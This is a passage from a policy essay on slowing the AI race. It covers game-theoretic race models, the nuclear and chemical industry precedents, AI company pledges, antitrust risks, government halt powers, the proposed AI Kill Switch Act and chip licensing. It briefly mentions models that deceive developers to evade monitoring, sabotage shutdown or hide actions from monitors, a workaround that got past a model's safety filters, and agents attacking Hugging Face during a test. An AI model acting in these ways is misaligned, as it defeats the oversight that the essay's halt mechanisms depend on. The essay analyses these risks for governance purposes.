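If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the follower considers losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 and still win, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the follower considers losing half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5), the leader can choose 0.6. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can be as careful as possible and still win.

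Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, they found that teams take more risk when they know more about their own and each other's skill, because a team that knows its rival is close behind can't be careful without risking its lead.

The actual race involves plenty of enmity. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. But the model's teams race only once and can't make agreements, inspect each other or punish anyone, whereas real companies might be able to do all three.

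### What could hold a joint pause together

At D = 200, a company that breaks a joint pause gains 78 − 43 = 35. The expected penalty has to exceed 35 to deter a breach, so if inspectors would catch only half of all breaches, the penalty itself has to exceed 70.

Competitors can also punish a breach by resuming the race. The company that broke the pause then gets 30 in each round instead of 43, so it loses 39 over three rounds of retaliation, which wipes out its gain. Retaliation works only if the others notice quickly and can still catch up. Amodei's main worry in September was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. If that continues, one round's lead could become permanent, and retaliation would come too late.

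Third, the market may reward the careful company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top." When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but points out that Anthropic also draws its competitors into a race to build superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate.

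Amodei's mechanism probably works for precautions that hurt a company much less than losing good researchers would. It is less likely to work for a pause. In the game, a company that pauses alone would need an extra 37 from grateful customers and recruits for pausing to be more profitable than continuing, while its profit from an ordinary race is only 50.

### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By the end of the 1980s, the main American trade association required its members to follow a programme called Responsible Care, with codes on subjects such as pollution, emergencies and the safety of chemical processes. For the programme's first decade, members reported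 on their own progress and did not have to let outsiders check it.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

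Companies that polluted more than was typical for their line of business were more likely to join. Emissions fell across the industry, but King and Lenox found no sign that the programme had sped up the decline, and members seemed to be improving more slowly than non-members. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so, so a heavy polluter could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to follow them.

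Members and non-members differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how members would have behaved without the programme. A later study by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) was more favourable, finding that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. The two findings are compatible. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant, so companies welcome advice on preventing one, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If that is the explanation, a voluntary programme helps companies do what is already in their interest and is weakest at preventing harm to others.

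### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

Nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO from the inside, called his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close all of their plants.

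INPO sends a team that includes engineers from other operators to each plant every year or two. The team watches the staff work for about two weeks and then grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a yearly meeting of the operators' chief executives, so an executive with a bad plant has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant endangers. The operators' joint insurer also charges less to cover plants with good grades.

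This was still not enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner changed only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant in March 1987. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years with little effect. The Commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the chairman and the president left the following year.

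Automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two a year in the early 1990s. Every operator belonged to INPO, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years. He has good evidence of how the pressure worked but weaker evidence of how much of the improvement INPO caused.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
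|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | A disaster hurt every company's reputation, but most could stay open | A disaster might close every plant |
| Inspection by peers | None required | Regular visits by teams that include other operators' engineers |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Shame before other chief executives, dearer insurance, complaints to the board |
| Regulator behind | Enforced pollution law, but not the industry's codes | Could close a plant |

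Most of the nuclear operators also had the advantage of being local monopolies with state-regulated prices, so they didn't lose customers to the operator in the next state when they closed a plant for repairs. They could share their best safety ideas and admit their failures to each other at little commercial cost. AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same customers and researchers.

### What the AI companies have promised

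AI companies have made or proposed several joint commitments since 2023.

| Commitment | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Nobody outside each company | No announced penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company reports on itself | Bad publicity |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody, since it only makes a request | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Evaluators whom the company lets in | A critical report |
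| White House accord, September 2026 | A board committee and an outside auditor at each company | Nothing in law |
| OpenAI's shared limits, November 2026 | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI doesn't say |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share good practice and information about threats. It resembles the useful part of Responsible Care, in which companies help each other do things they already want to do.

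The Seoul commitments went further. At a summit in South Korea, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company set its own level and judged for itself whether its models had reached it. Several published nothing by the deadline. When Anthropic decided in 2026 that it would no longer promise to pause even if its competitors did not, the other signatories had no agreed way to object.

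In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." According to Fortune (2026), the statement asks the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, if necessary. The signatures matter because staff have power, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. If researchers throughout the industry refused to work for any company that broke a joint pause, that company would be badly hurt even without a court's involvement, but the signatories asked for the government's help instead.

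### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

He does not want development to halt, but he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. His reason is that today's models, unlike those of 2023, can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it.

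Anthropic committed to only the first step, and the other leading companies quickly voiced support. Altman said OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would still leave each company free to use its best models internally. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

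The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether its models and training methods are safe. They could make a joint pause much easier to verify. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run the company delayed or will see the day the run begins. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, but it exempts safety work and decides for itself which research qualifies. An evaluator with an employee's access could see the schedule and question the exemptions.

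There was already one reason to believe Anthropic about the delay. Its prospectus mentioned the delay in October, and a company can be sued for making false statements to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something for this reason. Securities law therefore makes a listed company's statements to investors somewhat more credible than a blog post, although it doesn't punish a company for ending a pause.

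Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot replace them. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm paid that much has a strong reason to keep its client happy. The magazine also objects to METR, the nonprofit Amodei names as an example. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

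These ties don't prove that either evaluator is biased, and METR has published unflattering findings on OpenAI's systems. INPO avoided the problem by collecting money from all the operators and sending inspectors who would suffer if they missed something. AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund that chose the evaluators. But they probably wouldn't let in a competitor's engineers, who would see their models' secrets.

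An evaluator's report would also have to reach the people who could act on it. INPO's grades worked because the other chief executives heard them. A company keeping to a joint pause needs to know within days or weeks if a competitor has resumed training, but an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might not be able to disclose this.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

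- monitoring of its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks it again
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Boeing had nothing like the accord's last layer before its crashes, so the accord could help a board learn about danger in time. But the four layers do not limit how fast a company may go. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass audits under very different standards and learn little about each other.

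The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." INPO's members had a regulator that could close their plants, whereas the president who signed the accord had just rejected a slowdown. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows governments to turn the measures into law later. The meetings might grow into something like INPO if the companies gave a common body the right to inspect them.

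### A shared limit on capability

Altman wants to use the meetings for something more ambitious. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to cap the capability of their models until they can better understand and monitor them. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman linked this to the standards promised in the accord. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which the industry could relax as its safeguards improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and A News reports that they asked other developers to make the same commitment.

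They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text piece by piece and gives each actual next piece a probability, from p₁ to p_N. Its perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower scores. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute within one company, but it is less reliable for comparing companies, partly because their models divide text into pieces differently. If two models each give the same whole text a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 200, their perplexities are 10 and about 3.2, even though they predict the text equally well.

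Companies could solve that problem by agreeing on a text and a common unit of length. According to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes a more serious weakness, which is that perplexity doesn't measure the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. A company could stay within the limit and still make its systems much more capable. OpenAI also calculated its published scores with its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

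OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. That is a sensible place to start, since every other safeguard that relies on human judgement needs such monitoring. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

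Where the limit is set determines which companies it holds back. A company far below it gives up nothing by agreeing and can use the time to catch up, while the leader has to stop. OpenAI would be making a sacrifice if it proposed a limit at the level of its own best model, but if the limit were slightly higher, OpenAI could carry on for a while before the limit that bound everyone else also stopped it.

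Publishing scores also tells each company how close the others are, which is the drawback Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman identified. That knowledge could make the race more reckless if there is no enforceable limit. Companies under such a limit would need it, though, because they would have no other way to tell whether anyone had exceeded the limit.

### When slowing down together may be illegal

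Competitors who agree to produce less usually do it to raise prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a professional society of engineers could not defend its ban on price competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The society had claimed that cheap engineering would endanger the public. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because a pact to slow down can increase external harm as well as reduce it. In 1969 the government accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay devices that would reduce exhaust pollution, and the carmakers settled the case.

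Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

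People who win such cases can collect three times their losses. In the game, a joint pause is worth 13 more to each company than a race. If each company expected to lose more than 13 in lawsuits over the pause, both would prefer to race, even with perfect inspection and a large penalty for cheating. They also couldn't count on a court to enforce that penalty, since courts don't enforce illegal agreements.

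The simplest answer is an exemption. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. There are also partial protections in existing law:

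- Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of joint research face lower damages. Holland & Knight considers this protection incomplete, and a pact to do less research fits it badly.
- The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims. It did this for medical supplies in 2020. An agreement to slow AI would need a president who wanted one.

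Companies can also do a lot without agreeing on a pace of development. Each can hire evaluators, publish its own rules or warn the others about a new kind of attack. These steps carry much less legal risk than such an agreement would, but they leave each company free to speed up whenever it likes.

### A safety pact or a cartel

Several critics support the legal obstacles to competing companies holding each other back. Il Foglio argues that Amodei accepts a burden for Anthropic and asks governments to impose it on competitors, a known way of raising rivals' costs. The economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers for profit. Il Foglio thinks Amodei plays both roles. The American Conservative adds that new companies would struggle to afford to comply with the rules. Karpf (2026), in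 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

A company can profit from a rule that is also good for the public, so a profit motive doesn't show whether an agreement serves the public. The game suggests asking instead whether the companies would still want the agreement if there were no danger. With D = 0, each company earns 50 in a race and 45 in a joint pause, so they would want the pause only because it reduces risk. But if slowing down let both companies spend less on computing and charge more for the models they already sell, a joint pause might earn them 60 each. They would then want it even if AI were harmless, and consumers would have good reason to sue.

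An agreement is easier to defend if it covers only training and safeguards, not prices, and ends once the companies have met a published safety condition. Letting customers keep using existing models at the old price would also help. Even then, the companies would be deciding among themselves how long the public should wait for new models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei now thinks voluntary measures are insufficient and that only a law can ensure every company complies. A law would also remove much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule don't need to make an agreement with each other.

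## What governments can order that companies cannot

A law can impose the same stop on every developer, so many critics of company control want the state to govern catastrophic risk from AI as it governs nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Tallarita wrote in 2023 that no innovation in corporate governance could be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks," according to Board Agenda. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator Patty Murray has compared AI to nuclear weapons.

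The comparison with uranium fits the specialised chips that run the largest AI models better than it fits the models themselves. Few companies can make these chips, and a large number of them fills a building. Inspectors can weigh the uranium in a plant, but copies of a trained model can spread unseen. In that respect a model is more like a virus, which a thief can grow from a small sample.

### Four powers that companies lack

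A state can bind every competitor, and it can fine a company more than the $35 billion that a company gained by breaking a joint pause in the two-company game. It can also compel evidence through inspectors whom the company cannot choose or dismiss.

Officials can order a halt that the company does not want. In the earlier example of a service with many customers, an official could order a halt once the chance of disaster passed 1 in 10,000, while the company would wait until it reached 1 in 1,000.

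A state can forbid a system before it exists, whereas liability makes a company pay after it has done harm. A nuclear operator, for example, needs a licence before it can run a reactor. The operator has to show that the reactor is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against the operator.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, but with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from the US government to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites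 an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so.

The Commerce Department issued the order as an export control, which normally governs what goods and technology may go to foreigners. It has not published the order or stated its exact legal basis. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

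Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the government seemed worried about a workaround for Fable's safeguards but had offered only verbal evidence of it. The workaround consisted mainly of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround. It also argued that no developer can block every workaround, so the same standard would halt almost all new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts."

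Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique, and the government checked that it worked. Access returned in stages, under conditions that no statute had set. The last stage was the worldwide release of Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The government has not disclosed its reasons for the order, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was wise. The order does show that officials can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, against the company's wishes. In the same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

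The officials sent a letter, and Anthropic's staff carried it out using the company's own controls. If the models had been resisting shutdown, the staff could not have done so. A government can supply a reason to stop and the power to order it, but engineering determines whether controls exist and whether the system responds to them. A government has to require that engineering before it is needed, as Congress did in 1893 when it made American railroads fit trains with brakes that the driver could control.

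### Forty sets of rules

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks that govern AI, either internationally or in the United States, Europe, China, Korea or Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding duty or power to stop anything.

| Law | What it can stop | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems in use; the supply of general-purpose models | Users and overseers of the system; national authorities; the European Commission |
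| Korea's informatization law | A running system that threatens lives | The head of any central government agency |
| Vietnam's AI law | A running system, after a serious incident | The developer or provider, or a state agency |
| Korea's 2026 AI law | A breach of safety duties | The science minister, after an investigation |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content, or the service | The provider, then regulators |
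| China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI | A service with a major security threat | The provider, then regulators |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Use of a system altered so that it cannot label its output | The company that licensed it |

Of the forty laws, only the EU's, Korea's older law and Vietnam's provide for stopping a system in operation. None of the forty covers the chips or the power supply, or specifies who may allow a halted system to restart.

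Perez's count leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, including the export controls behind the June directive. It therefore shows how little the rules written for AI cover stopping, but it understates what governments can do.

The EU has the strongest standing power over frontier models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

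The AI Act will also require high-risk systems, such as those that make important decisions about people, to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to "a halt in a safe state." The Act does not define a safe state or let public officials press the button. A business using such a system will have to suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, but will rely heavily on the provider's instructions to recognise the danger. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, which is fast enough for a faulty hiring tool, but an attack by a swarm of agents could be over before the report arrived.

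No American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system. A week before the June directive, President Trump asked officials in Executive Order 14409 to design a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. That section of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House accord of September adds audits but has no provision for halting a system, and the conditions that two attorneys general set in 2025 bind only OpenAI.

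California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law specifies what officials should do with a report or gives them power to interrupt the model.

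California also forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must keep an anonymous channel for such warnings and report on it to their directors every quarter. A channel like this might have carried the Boeing factory manager's warning to the board.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would give a federal official the missing power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year from outside users.

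The US AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to be able to refuse new requests, cut off particular users, reduce a system's computing power, disable single abilities and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a defined incident, in proportion to the danger. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a system that sabotages a shutdown command or hides its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators, and officials could inspect its premises to confirm that it had obeyed.

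Senator John Kennedy objects to putting any government "in charge of the kill switch." The bill splits that role between officials, who would decide, and the company, which would carry out the decision on its own servers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but it would have to comply in the meantime.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have applied to the attack by OpenAI's agents that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, and the company had not released the model. A company could also avoid the bill's requirements by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use. The bill applies only after an incident, so an official with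 good evidence of a coming disaster would have to wait for a smaller incident before using it.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that ignored the order for a year and gained $35 billion, an illustrative figure from the two-company game, would still be at least $27.7 billion better off, unless courts or its own staff stopped it.

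In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its chances may improve in the next Congress, because Democrats have won both houses and elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in the House.

Congress is also arguing about whether federal law should prevent states from going further. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bill, would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now proposes to override only the weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

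### Officials who know less than the company

Developers design most of the tests of their own models and interpret the results, so an official who gives an order will usually know less about the model than the company that receives it. Halting a machine without understanding it can cause an accident. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive of an oil train parked above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Following the railway's instructions, they left the locomotive switched off. The engine had been maintaining pressure in the air brakes, and the driver had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

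The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this problem by letting the company carry out the order and allowing officials to require a switch to a backup or an earlier model. But a company that opposes the order could exaggerate the danger of obeying it. Officials need their own engineers, or independent evaluators with a legal right of access, to know when to believe such a warning.

Aviation regulators also depend on manufacturers for much of what they know, but they can act before they have a full explanation. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Europe the next day and the United States the day after, before investigators had established the cause. The American order immediately grounded every MAX in the country except those already in the air, which could finish their flights. It ended in November 2020, when the regulator specified the repairs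 each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

The MAX case also supports the view that governments act too slowly. The American regulator already had an alarming estimate of the risk after the first crash, and was the last major regulator to act after the second. AI agents leave less time to act, because 700 agents can do more than 1,000 hours of work if an order to stop them takes 90 minutes to carry out. Public orders are therefore better suited to keeping a model off the market or pausing its development. For emergencies, officials can help most by requiring the company in advance to build a fast halt and write down when its staff must use it.

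Officials may also shut down more than necessary. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the American government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the order treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government replaced it with a similar one. One study Perez cites puts the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks an AI kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to end an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also said that companies might do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety.

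The June directive partly supports Thierer's first worry, since officials withdrew two models without publishing a reason. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, expire soon unless officials justify it again, and say what the company must do to restart. The Kill Switch Act allows quick review but sets no expiry date or conditions for restarting. Thierer's second worry is weaker, because competition has already led Anthropic to drop its strictest promise. A legal minimum would at least stop companies from going below it.

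### Governments that want less caution

A regulator can become too friendly with the industry it regulates. The Commerce Department, which stopped Anthropic's models in June, also decides which AI chips American companies may sell abroad. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the government agreed to let the company sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. The lobbying shows that companies with a lot to lose will try to influence whoever can stop them, though it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong.

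A government may also press a company to be less careful than it wants to be. In February 2026 Anthropic clashed with the Department of Defense over the government's demands. In an abstract posted on LexBlog, the legal scholar Andrew Muchin Goldblatt calls this kind of pressure "sovereign compulsion" and argues that no private company can resist it. Anthropic did resist, at what Goldblatt considers an existential risk to its business, while OpenAI, which had a more elaborate governance structure, did not visibly do so. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leaders' convictions rather than the form of the company.

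With only one dispute and two companies, it is hard to separate the effects of the leaders from those of the structures around them. But the case is a reason not to give the state unlimited control over AI in the name of safety. A statute can let officials order a halt without letting them order a release or the removal of a safeguard. This limit would protect a careful company legally, but a government that is also a large customer might still be able to pressure it.

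### Licences for models and chips

A licensing law would make developers get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Companies could not avoid the rule by keeping a model for internal use, and officials could act before an incident. The main drawback is delay. Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry.

A six-month review that delayed benefits worth $5 billion would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 1 in 2,000. The reduction could easily be that large, but nobody can measure such a small change for a new kind of system. A licensing authority would rely on the same uncertain safety cases that OpenAI's managers now judge, although it would not profit from approving them.

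Another proposal is to license the chips. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested in 2024 that each chip contain a security module that lets it run only while it holds a current licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew. Refusing to renew the licences could halt a system whose developer had lost control of it, provided the system could not forge a licence or move to chips without the module.

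Shorter licences stop chips sooner when renewal is refused, but they also cause more chips to stop by mistake when the renewal service fails. Suppose that chips renew on staggered dates, each when its licence runs out. If licences last T days, a chip will stop T/2 days, on average, after renewals are first refused. If the renewal service fails for d days, where d is less than T, about d/T of the chips will stop by mistake.

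| Length of licence | Average time to stop a chip | Chips stopped by a one-day failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | About 3% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | About 14% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | All of them |

Even one-day licences are too slow for an emergency. A regulator could cancel licences early, but only if the chips checked in with it often, and hospitals and power grids that use AI would then depend on that connection. Anyone who stole the signing keys could keep forbidden chips running, and anyone who controlled the renewal service could shut down a competitor or another country's data centres. The scheme would not cover chips already in use unless their makers could add the check through an update.

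A simpler power would apply to the data centres instead. Perez wants emergency orders to cover cloud companies and the services that connect agents to their tools, with a plan agreed before anyone deploys the system. Without such a power, those companies' help is voluntary. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet from 2008, software companies and internet registries formed a coalition to contain it. One participant later said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

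### Developers in other countries

A national order does not bind foreign developers. In the earlier example of five companies with equally risky systems, if one country halts the three companies on its territory, the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from nearly 5 in 1,000 to nearly 2 in 1,000. The other two may also use the time to catch up. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, opposes a pause for this reason. "China's not going to stop," he said in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu also rejects a slowdown, though both men support a kill switch.

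Governments that reason like Guthrie face the same race as the companies, with no higher authority to fine whoever cheats. They have more to lose from a catastrophe. A country that would suffer a fifth of a $10 trillion disaster stands to lose $2 trillion, well above the $1.125 trillion at which a player in the two-company game pauses whatever its competitor does. But governments also expect to gain more from winning, including military power, which would raise the loss needed to make them stop.

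An agreement between governments would need inspections. Chips are the easiest thing to count, but the United States has had trouble keeping track of even those. In November 2026 it restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. That month it also issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent such chips in overseas data centres. Inspectors would have to know where each large group of chips was, who was using it and for what. Governments would be reluctant to allow such inspections in data centres that also do military work.
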